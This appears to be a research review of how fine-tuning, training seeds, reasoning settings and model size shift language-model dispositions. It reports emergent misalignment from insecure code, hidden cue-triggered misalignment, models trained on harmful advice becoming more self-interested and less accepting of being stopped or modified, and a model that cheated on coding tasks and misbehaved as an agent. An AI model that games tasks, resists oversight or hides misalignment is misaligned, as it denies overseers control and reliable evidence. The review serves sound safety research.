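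*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that OLMo's assistant training lowered capitulation by roughly 0.15 or less. This needn't contradict the doubling, because giving in under pressure and agreeing with a false claim are different behaviors, and the comparison covers all of post-training instead of a single stage.

The preference data also differed. Most of OLMo's pairs consist of a preferred answer from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, and a rejected answer from a weak model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone made the model more sycophantic than training on the full dataset did. Training only on pairs that GPT had judged produced less than half of the full dataset's effect. The researchers could predict the trained model's sycophancy from the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers.

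This is hard to see in individual pairs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes attempts to find the source of the sycophancy with an LLM judge and probes that look for it in a model's activations. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behavior only slightly more than baseline methods did. The suspected cause is that DPO teaches the difference between two answers, as its formula suggests. A slight difference in sycophancy between the strong and weak models could add up over thousands of pairs, even if hardly any single answer looks sycophantic. If so, classifying the stance of each answer, as Bhatia and colleagues did, could also miss a small but consistent difference.

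The choice of topics may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, which their preference data probably reflect, but they have less reason to prefer one side on immigration.

Evidence that SFT is important also comes from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been through SFT after pretraining. The released models, which had also been through the later stages, scored very similarly to the SFT-only versions on tests of alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests and cheating on a programming task. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The models may also differ in ways that average scores don't show,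 because two models can give unsafe answers equally often but to different requests.

A trait traced to SFT can still be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering examples of unwanted behavior out of the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Neither stage is the main source of character in every model. Large changes occur where the data consistently favor one kind of behavior, which can happen at either stage, and people who read the data can miss this pattern.

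### Repeating the training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed one pretraining run of each model, and Bhatia and colleagues report one drift figure for each combination of model, data and method. But training depends on a random seed, which typically determines the order of the examples and, in pretraining, the initial weights. The same recipe with another seed produces a different model, and some of its traits may differ too.

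Pretraining is so expensive that few researchers repeat it. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of open models for studying how training works, trained each model once and estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. But the study examined performance on language tasks and the models' internal workings, so its findings don't guarantee that a model's character is stable.

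Repeating a fine-tune takes less compute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one with the same data and settings but a different seed each time. The variance in accuracy between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually reflect. If character varies similarly between runs, error bars based only on the number of test questions are much too narrow for claims about a training recipe.

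In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came closer to measuring character. They tested models for 32 cognitive biases and scored each from −1 to 1. One was anchoring, where a model chooses a higher share of a budget after being asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination.

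Some biases were consistent across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. The average profile over three seeds correlated with that of the developers' own fine-tuned model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These figures fall short of 1 partly by chance and partly because the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, using only a fraction of one dataset.

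They then tested whether models with the same pretraining had more similar profiles than models with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028 and random groups gave 0.014. Pretraining mattered more, and the same was true for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But 0.104 is a weak grouping, so the researchers' claim that models "overwhelmingly retain their pretraining biases" is too strong. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, not just in pretraining text.

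In a larger experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models, varying the pretraining and post-training seeds. The models' patterns of refusal correlated at 0.984 when only the post-training seed differed, but at 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed as well. So even with identical data, a pretraining run can give a model traits that persist through post-training. A finding about OLMo 3 may therefore be partly specific to the one run its developers released.

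This limits which kinds of stability a single run can show. It can't show rank-order stability, because one model has no order to keep. Nor can it show mean-level change across the models that a recipe would produce. The change in one run is

observed change = average effect of the training + deviation of this run + measurement noise

and more test questions reduce only the noise. Structural consistency is also out of reach in the usual sense, which requires several models to see whether those that flatter more also give in more. A single run can only reveal whether the two behaviors rise and fall together over time.

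Following one model through its checkpoints can show absolute change in that model. It can also show ipsative stability if researchers measure enough traits on comparable scales. Four steering effects are too few to show this, and they don't measure default behavior.

Researchers would have to repeat a training stage with different seeds to learn what it generally does. Suppose the effect of preference optimization on a stance varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a single run shifted the stance by 0.27, the average effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Five runs with the same average shift would narrow that range to between about 0.18 and 0.36.

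## Changing a model on purpose by fine-tuning

Comparing checkpoints can show that a model has changed, but seldom which part of its training caused the change. Fine-tuning experiments are better at finding causes. Researchers train one copy of a model on examples they choose and another on a harmless version of those examples, then compare the two copies. If the copies differ by more than chance in a disposition that the examples did not involve, the difference between the two sets of examples probably caused it.

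Many of these experiments train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights as they are.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the models went on to praise Nazis and suggest electrocution as a cure for boredom. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to harmful behavior on unrelated prompts.

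The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did. The lower figure is the better guide because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers chose the smaller set for its interesting answers.

The same code had little effect when the requests gave it an educational purpose, as Kaplan notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The damage must therefore have depended on what the request implied about an assistant that would write the code.

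Fine-tuning affected some models less than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when asked for code. Qwen 2.5 models changed relatively little. In another experiment that Kaplan summarizes, nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.07% of the time before training on insecure code and 0.68% of the time after.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested resistance more systematically. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for each model. Each model completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and an LLM judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds.

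Three more models did so with only one of the two seeds. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored worse after training on insecure code than on secure code, by 0.99 points with the first seed (not significant) and 2.06 points with the second (significant). Training it only once could have produced either result.

Resistance also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became more misaligned. Part of that change would be expected from training on reckless advice, since several of the test sentences were about harm and safety. The models' answers to general factual questions are a better test of side effects, and 7 of the 12 models became less truthful on those.

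The misalignment from insecure code tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming significantly more misaligned. Stopping early therefore looks like a useful precaution, but searching for the latest checkpoint that passes a test favors checkpoints that pass by luck.

### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

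In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the code. They found significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes, so this version is less harmless than it first looked.

They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the examples.

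The cue doesn't have to involve code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

In the equation y = μ + κ + ε, this training barely changed μ, the model's average level on ordinary prompts, but it did change κ, the shift that comes with a particular kind of prompt. A drift test should use the same prompts before and after training, but it can still miss such a change if none of those prompts resembles the training data.

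Researchers at OpenAI found that further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment, Quanta Magazine reports, but the repair can be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

### Less repeatable answers

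Fine-tuning can change how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated, as well as their average. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave a questionnaire about moral views to four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, before and after training on secure or insecure code. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas. Costa and Vicente measured repeatability as one divided by the average standard deviation of those ten answers.

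Repeatability fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. A 60% fall means the answers vary 2.5 times as much as before. If a researcher calculates the smallest detectable change from the original model's noise alone, the standard error of a before-and-after difference will be proportional to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, when it should be √(1² + 2.5²), or about 2.7. The correct threshold is nearly twice as high, so some of the drift the researcher reports may be extra noise.

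The models also gave more extreme answers after fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose one end of the scale for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. On a Big Five questionnaire, the figures were 30%, 27% and 60%, so training on harmless, secure code made answers more extreme only on the first questionnaire. These results all concern personas that the researchers assigned, and a model's default character may be steadier.

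### Harmful advice in measured doses

Kaplan measured the noise separately in every version of the two open models he tested. These were Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such step. The training data came from 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers from 0 to 100% and kept the questions, the number of examples and the training settings the same.

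He then tested three dispositions. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources and powers its task doesn't need. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. He asked each of these 60 questions in six wordings. A further 35 prompts were harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each reply as aligned or not.

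Every comparison was paired, which means that both models answered the same questions:

drift = average over questions of (aligned share after harmful training − aligned share after correct training)

Pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Comparing against the model trained on correct advice, instead of the unmodified model, separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

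Kaplan treated the 30 questions as independent, but not the 180 wordings, since a model that fails one wording of a question tends to fail the others. This correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would be with independent wordings. Ignoring it would make error bars too narrow by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7.

For the null test, each version of each model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any observed difference is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the 5% expected by chance.

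Kaplan also stated the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The 0.84 allows for chance variation, because a true shift of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. For self-interest, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Llama and in Qwen with reasoning off. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so only very large changes would show. Halving any of these figures would require four times as many questions.

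A better judge would reduce the noise only slightly. When the judge scored the same replies twice, it gave matching labels 98.5% of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to 84.5% of the self-interest questions after training on harmful advice alone, compared with 96.6% after training on correct advice. None of the training examples involved an AI seeking resources for itself.

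### Changes that an average can hide

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary test of seven dispositions. In that test, training on harmful advice lowered the overall share of aligned answers by 2.6 points, a change that was not statistically significant (interval −8.2 to +2.4). But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and, less certainly, by about 16 on oversight.

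Suppose a score averages k dispositions, training lowers m of them by Δ each, and the rest stay the same. The average falls by mΔ/k. Averaging also reduces the noise, from s for a single disposition to s/√k if all are equally noisy and independent. The change relative to the noise is therefore

(mΔ/k) / (s/√k) = (m/√k) × (Δ/s)

With two of seven dispositions affected, m/√k is 0.76, so the overall score is a weaker test than either affected disposition alone. If all seven had moved together, the overall score would have been 2.6 times as sensitive as a single one. An overall score is therefore much better at detecting a general decline in behavior than at detecting a narrow one.

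Testing seven dispositions separately gives seven chances of a false positive, and the largest of the seven changes is usually an overestimate. To address this, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two dispositions before the main experiments. The effect on self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12 but persisted. The effect on oversight was not robust when reasoning was turned on.

An overall score is a kind of mean level, taken across one model's dispositions, so it can't reveal a change in the profile's shape. Ipsative stability is meant to measure that, but a high value can also be falsely reassuring. After fine-tuning on correct advice, Qwen's share of aligned responses was 96.6% for self-interest, 88.5% for oversight and 78.6% for harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the shares were 84.5%, 85.8% and 62.3%. The two profiles correlate at 0.87, even though the model complied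 with 38% of harmful requests after harmful advice and 21% after correct advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results are also a reason to report each disposition separately. Fifteen of their training runs on insecure code produced either broad misalignment or less truthful answers, and only five produced both.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training almost completely until harmful answers made up 90% of the data. Kaplan then switched the reasoning off and tested the same weights again:

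| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen's self-interest drift with reasoning | Qwen's self-interest drift without reasoning | Llama's self-interest drift | Qwen's harmful medical answers with reasoning | Qwen's harmful medical answers without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
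| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

Drift is measured in percentage points, and a negative number means fewer aligned answers. With reasoning off, the model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The difference between reasoning on and off is clearest in the version with a 75% harmful share. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was within 3 points of the score for the version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off it was 30 points worse.

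In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and found that very little reasoning was needed to reduce the drift. At 75% harmful, the drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with 256 tokens, a limit that usually stopped the model before it had finished reasoning. At 100% harmful, 256 tokens removed only about half of the drift.

One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect. Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots. With 75% harmful data, this reduced the drift from 22.9 to 14.9 points, while the same amount of real reasoning reduced it to 4.7. Having a reasoning phase may therefore matter in itself, though the effect of the filler was uncertain. The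 content of the reasoning clearly matters more.

The limits of the scale may also help explain why harmful data had a smaller measured effect with reasoning on. Reasoning makes every version more aligned, and differences between versions look smaller when nearly all answers are aligned. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of aligned answers, can help check this because they stretch the ends of the scale. With reasoning off, 75% harmful data lowered the aligned share from 87.8% to 57.4%, a fall of 1.68 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the same fall from the starting point of 96.6% would end at 84%, a drop of about 12 points. Kaplan measured a drop of 1.2 points. By this estimate, the scale could account for a good part of the gap between the 30-point and 1-point drops, but not all of it.

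When Kaplan had the end of the reasoning classified as well as the answer, fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. So the model does not seem to have reached a harmful plan in its reasoning and then written a harmless answer.

The results with reasoning on may somewhat understate the drift. When the model ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, and these longest attempts may have contained more of the drift. When the reasoning was instead cut off at 4,096 tokens, a drift of about 4 points remained at the 75% harmful dose. Most doses had only one training run, so the jump may not occur exactly at 90%.

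Reasoning doesn't always make answers safer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that four Qwen3 models gave more misaligned answers with reasoning on, across three tests of harmful requests. For the 32-billion-weight model, the misalignment rate on one test was 30.2% with reasoning and 4.5% without. These results don't contradict Kaplan's, because the models had not been through his harmful training and the tests covered only harmful requests. But they do mean we can't assume the reasoning-on score is an upper or lower limit for every model.

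### Which behavior is the model's character?

Kaplan describes the results with reasoning off as the ones that show what training did. His measurements of the model's activations seem to support this. He measured how far the activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, much like a persona vector. At 75% harmful, they had moved 71% of the way to where they ended up at 100%, and the self-interest drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its full size.

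This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Kaplan also took the activation readings with reasoning off. The readings confirm that the weights had changed, but not that behavior without reasoning is more genuine. They were also unspecific, since training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested. That shift was about twice as large as the one the harmful content then added.

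One could argue instead for judging a model by its answers after reasoning, since those are what users get if it normally reasons first. People also have impulses that they overrule on reflection, and we usually count the reflection as part of their character. But operators often shorten or disable a model's reasoning to save money, which no one can do to a person's ability to reflect.

Neither setting asks the model to play a role, so both sets of answers count as its character, defined as what a model does when no one has assigned it a persona. It makes more sense to say the weights have two dispositions, one for direct answers and one for answers after reasoning, than to call one real and the other a mask. The same goes for the models that were misaligned only in Python strings. Because a test result applies only to the settings tested, a claim that a model's character is stable should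 name the reasoning setting as well as the weights.

### Training a persona to last

Developers also fine-tune models to give them a particular character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published an open method for doing this and used it to train 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, in three stages:

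1. They wrote a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers.
3. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. SFT on this introspective data completed the training.

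To test whether a persona holds in a later turn, the researchers had the original model answer a first question. They then gave the trained model that conversation, followed by the request "Tell me more." The earlier answer pulls the trained model back toward the ordinary assistant style.

A classifier had to guess from the second answer which of the 11 personas had written it. Its F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

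For the sarcastic persona, precision is the share of answers labeled sarcastic that really came from the sarcastic model, and recall is the share of the sarcastic model's answers that the classifier labeled correctly. Averaged over the personas, the scores were:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and introspective data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

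The introspective stage evidently helped, but perhaps only because it added more training on text in the persona's style. The researchers did not compare it with training on the same amount of other text from the persona. The F1 score also measures only whether a persona is recognizable, so it could miss a persona becoming weaker. A sarcastic model could become much milder and still be easy to tell from a poetic one.

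Maiya and colleagues also told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. The models often dropped personas set by an instruction in the prompt but mostly kept trained ones. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's default behavior. But all of these tests apply pressure within a conversation, so they don't show whether the persona would last through another round of training, which a developer who plans to update the model needs to know.

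The training also made the three models, which come from different developers, more alike. The researchers repeatedly let each model choose which of two traits to express, from a list of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. However, GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred training answers and also judged which trait each model had chosen, so a bias in GLM 4.5 Air could have exaggerated the convergence.

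### Specialist text and single traits

Character might also change as a by-product of learning a subject. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on specialist text to make 11 variants, such as a legal analyst trained on court documents and a literary classicist trained on old books. They then gave each variant a 1,000-item Big Five test. They conclude that exposure to a field gives a model a stable personality profile.

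The scores don't support that. The original model is a base model, and its answers look much like random ones. It averaged between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, and the variants averaged between 2.75 and 3.46. Picking randomly from five options would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's standard deviations were 1.32 to 1.44.

Some differences may still be real. With about 200 items per trait and a standard deviation of 1.3, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.13, so a gap of more than 0.25 is unlikely to be due to chance. Extraversion fell in all 11 variants, whatever text they were trained on, and in two of them it fell from the original model's 3.33 to 2.91. The drop across all variants suggests either that further training in general lowers the score or that the original model's score was unusually high. The researchers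 would also have needed to retest the variants before calling the profiles stable.

Adapters allow more targeted changes. Researchers used a modified version of Open Character Training to make ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. Each adapter changed its target trait most but also changed the others. Lowering agreeableness also made the model comply with harmful requests more often, perhaps because the training described agreeableness as concern for others as well as compliance.

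The control in that experiment shows why all such work needs one. It was an adapter from the same training process, with a constitution that told the model not to stand out on any of the five traits. It still changed how often the model apologized for a correct answer after a user objected, and the change was almost as large as with the adapter for high agreeableness. A developer who compared the agreeableness adapter only with the unmodified model would have attributed the effect to agreeableness, when it came largely from the training process.

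*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that a persona's strength on trained topics often has a regular relationship to its strength on other topics, so it may be possible to forecast some effects of a fine-tune.

### From small experiments to ordinary updates

Kaplan's two models have 8 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest assistants, but his results don't necessarily overstate the risk in larger models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned consistently after fine-tuning on insecure code, so a small model staying aligned is poor evidence that a large one would.

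It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Qwen3-32B, trained on harmful medical advice without reasoning, still gave misaligned answers when reasoning was turned on. But all of its training answers were harmful, and at that proportion the drift was visible in Qwen3.5-9B too.

Ordinary updates differ from these experiments even more in their data. A developer is unlikely to choose a dataset in which three quarters of the examples are harmful. The realistic worry is a small share of bad examples in a large, mostly good dataset, and Kaplan's results provide little evidence about that. With reasoning off, the lowest share of harmful examples he tested was 25%, and the resulting drift of 4.7 points was below the 8 points his test could reliably detect. Dubiński and colleagues' work is more relevant because they found misaligned answers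 to prompts with coding cues when insecure code made up just 5% of the data.

The harmless controls may be the best guide to routine fine-tuning. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's, and Qwen's with reasoning off was 31 points lower. But Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and his second judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, rated Llama's replies to harmful requests 0.46 points better after the training. The evidence is stronger for the loss of repeatability that Costa and Vicente found after training on secure code, because it appeared in all four of their large models.

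Emergent misalignment can also arise without supervised fine-tuning on planted examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning models produced it too. In the case closest to a real update, described by Kaplan, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks in a company's actual training environments and then became misaligned on six evaluations. Further safety training on chat prompts made its chat behavior look aligned, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

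These results show that a routine change could have such side effects, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require comparing a sample of real updates with the versions before them. To check a particular update, a developer can use Kaplan's design, training one version with the new data and another with a harmless substitute of the same size, then testing both with reasoning on and off. Adding test prompts that resemble the new data would help find changes that appear only in response to cues.

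## Comparing small and large models

Researchers run most training experiments on small models because retraining large ones costs too much. Whether the results apply to the assistants people use depends partly on how character changes with size, which raises three separate questions:

- Does the average level of a trait rise or fall as models get larger?
- Do a model's answers become steadier?
- Do model families keep their order on a trait at every size?

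A trait's average can rise with model size whether or not training recipes keep the same ranking, and neither result shows how much each model varies from run to run. A developer who uses small models to choose between two recipes mainly needs the ranking to hold in large models, while a safety tester may need to know how often a large model actually flatters people.

### One questionnaire in 250 orders

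*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of steadiness. Its test framework, PERSIST, combines a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated one statement at a time from 1 to 5, with their earlier answers still in the conversation, and repeated this in 250 random question orders. The study also tested them with 100 rewordings of each question, with several personas, with reasoning, and without their earlier answers. It collected more than two million responses in all.

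The abstract reports 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion weights, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two versions of Claude whose size is unknown. DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude appear only in the reasoning experiments, which leaves 23 models for comparing sizes. Four have more than 50 billion weights, and only Llama 3.1 405B has more than 400 billion.

Larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, manipulative, narcissistic and callous. Their answers also varied less, but Tosato and colleagues still report standard deviations above 0.3 points in models with more than 400 billion weights, which they regard as substantial instability.

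A standard deviation of 0.3 can reflect a small change in answers. For example, a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If the answers to a trait's nine questions shift independently, the trait score has a standard deviation of only 0.1, about an eighth of the spread among people. If all nine shift together, it is 0.3. Even with an average of 0.3, the answers to a few questions could vary widely.

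The models ran at temperature 0, so they always chose their most probable answer, and this variation was not random noise. Reordering the questions mattered only because the earlier answers stayed in the models' context. The study therefore measured κ, the effect of context, in the equation y = μ + κ + ε.

The decline in variation with size has a possible explanation that doesn't involve steadier character. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers with an average of m can have a standard deviation of at most

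√((m − 1)(5 − m))

On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of a model's answers to a question can be as high as 2 when the average answer is 3, but no higher than 0.62 when the average is 4.9. Larger models gave more extreme answers, which left less room for variation, and Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this may have reduced the variation they measured. Comparing only questions with similar average answers at every model size would help test this.

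### Reasoning, conversation history and personas

GPT-OSS's answers varied more at higher reasoning effort, and the answers of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude varied more with reasoning than without it. The experiment used a temperature of 0.6, so each word of the reasoning was partly a random choice that could lead to a different answer.

The models were usually more certain of the final digit after reasoning, even though that digit varied more between runs. One would expect this, because once the reasoning reaches "agree", a 4 is nearly certain to follow, and a different line of reasoning would have made a 2 just as certain. The researchers, however, call the result paradoxical.

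Conversation history made the four models with more than 50 billion weights more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. Perhaps large models use their earlier answers to stay consistent, while small ones are mostly distracted by them. The reported significance for the large models (p < 0.001) must have been calculated by treating questions, not models, as the data points, because the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give with four pairs is 0.125. The result is therefore solid for these four models but weaker evidence about large models in general. The correlation of −0.51 across all 23 models is better evidence. It means that as size increased, history tended to reduce variation more or increase it less.

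Rewording the questions significantly increased variation compared with reordering them, but only in the four large models. Large models might detect slight differences in meaning that small ones miss, so some of this variation might reflect better reading.

According to the abstract, misaligned personas were also more variable than the default assistant. The detailed results support this for only one of the two misaligned personas, a character with schizophrenia. The antisocial persona was not significantly more variable than the default assistant. A model playing someone with schizophrenia may answer erratically to fit the role.

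### Do models lack a basis for consistent behavior?

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. Their data can't establish that, because they asked models about themselves and gave them no tasks. An assistant's answers about whether it "is talkative" could change even if the length of its responses stayed the same. In Contreras's study of 25 models, self-reports had almost no relationship to behavior that people could observe, although Han and colleagues found a somewhat closer match in some large models.

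The claim about architecture is even weaker. Conversation history and some personas changed the amount of variation while the architecture stayed the same. To show that the architecture is the cause, the researchers would have to compare different designs or find that no training removes the problem.

They have a good reply to the objection that human questionnaires don't suit models. When they rewrote the items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, the answers varied about as much as before, though the new items were still self-descriptions.

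The rise in agreeableness and similar traits may partly reflect larger models' better understanding of the test items. A model that gives every item the same digit scores in the middle of a balanced scale, while one that understands the statements and describes itself as a good assistant scores well above the middle. Scores would therefore rise with model size even if behavior toward users stayed the same.

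The smallest models provide some evidence for this. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every Big Five item, including the 1-billion-weight versions of Llama and Gemma. But one of the five had 30 billion weights. Across 46 open models, the strength of response bias correlated with size at only −0.14 to −0.25, and none of these correlations was significant. A larger model's questionnaire score is therefore not much more trustworthy than a smaller model's.

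### Does sycophancy grow with size?

An early study suggested that larger models are more sycophantic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of behavioral tests and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) applied three of these tests to Google's PaLM models, using opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Agreement with the user increased by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion weights, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion.

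The blogger nostalgebraist disputed the finding early, in a 2023 post titled *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. The post is cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

Newer studies of factual questions mostly find that larger assistants give in less to pressure. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion weights. Each model chose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. On the questions it could answer, the researchers then added pressure toward the wrong option, such as a bribe or an expert's opinion. The expert's opinion changed the answer most often, in 55% of cases.

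They also split each result into two parts. The truth margin is how strongly the model prefers the right answer before any pressure,

S₀ = log P(right) − log P(wrong)

and ΔS is how far the pressure moves that preference. The model gives in when S₀ + ΔS falls below zero. It can therefore become more resistant by knowing the answer more firmly or by reacting less to pressure.

Larger instruction-tuned models gave in to pressure clearly less often. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the truth margin rose by a median of 7.68, while the reaction to pressure improved by only 1.44. Most of the gain therefore came from firmer knowledge. A large assistant might be nearly as deferential as a small one when both are equally unsure of the answer, and a developer who measured only how often it gave in would miss this.

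*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that sycophancy falls as models get larger. But *SyPS* (2026) found that models with 7 to 14 billion weights differed widely in how much social cues affected them, so size is a poor predictor of how any particular model will behave.

More capable models can be more sycophantic on hard problems. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard math problems, while GPT-3.5 never did. The proposed explanation is that justifying a wrong answer takes skill. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 did follow wrong hints 24 to 32% of the time. But these two models differ in much more than size.

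The old and new findings may both be right, since agreeing with someone's politics is different from abandoning a known fact. Knowing more helps a model resist false claims, but it doesn't help on questions with no right answer.

### Coherent preferences and scattered mistakes

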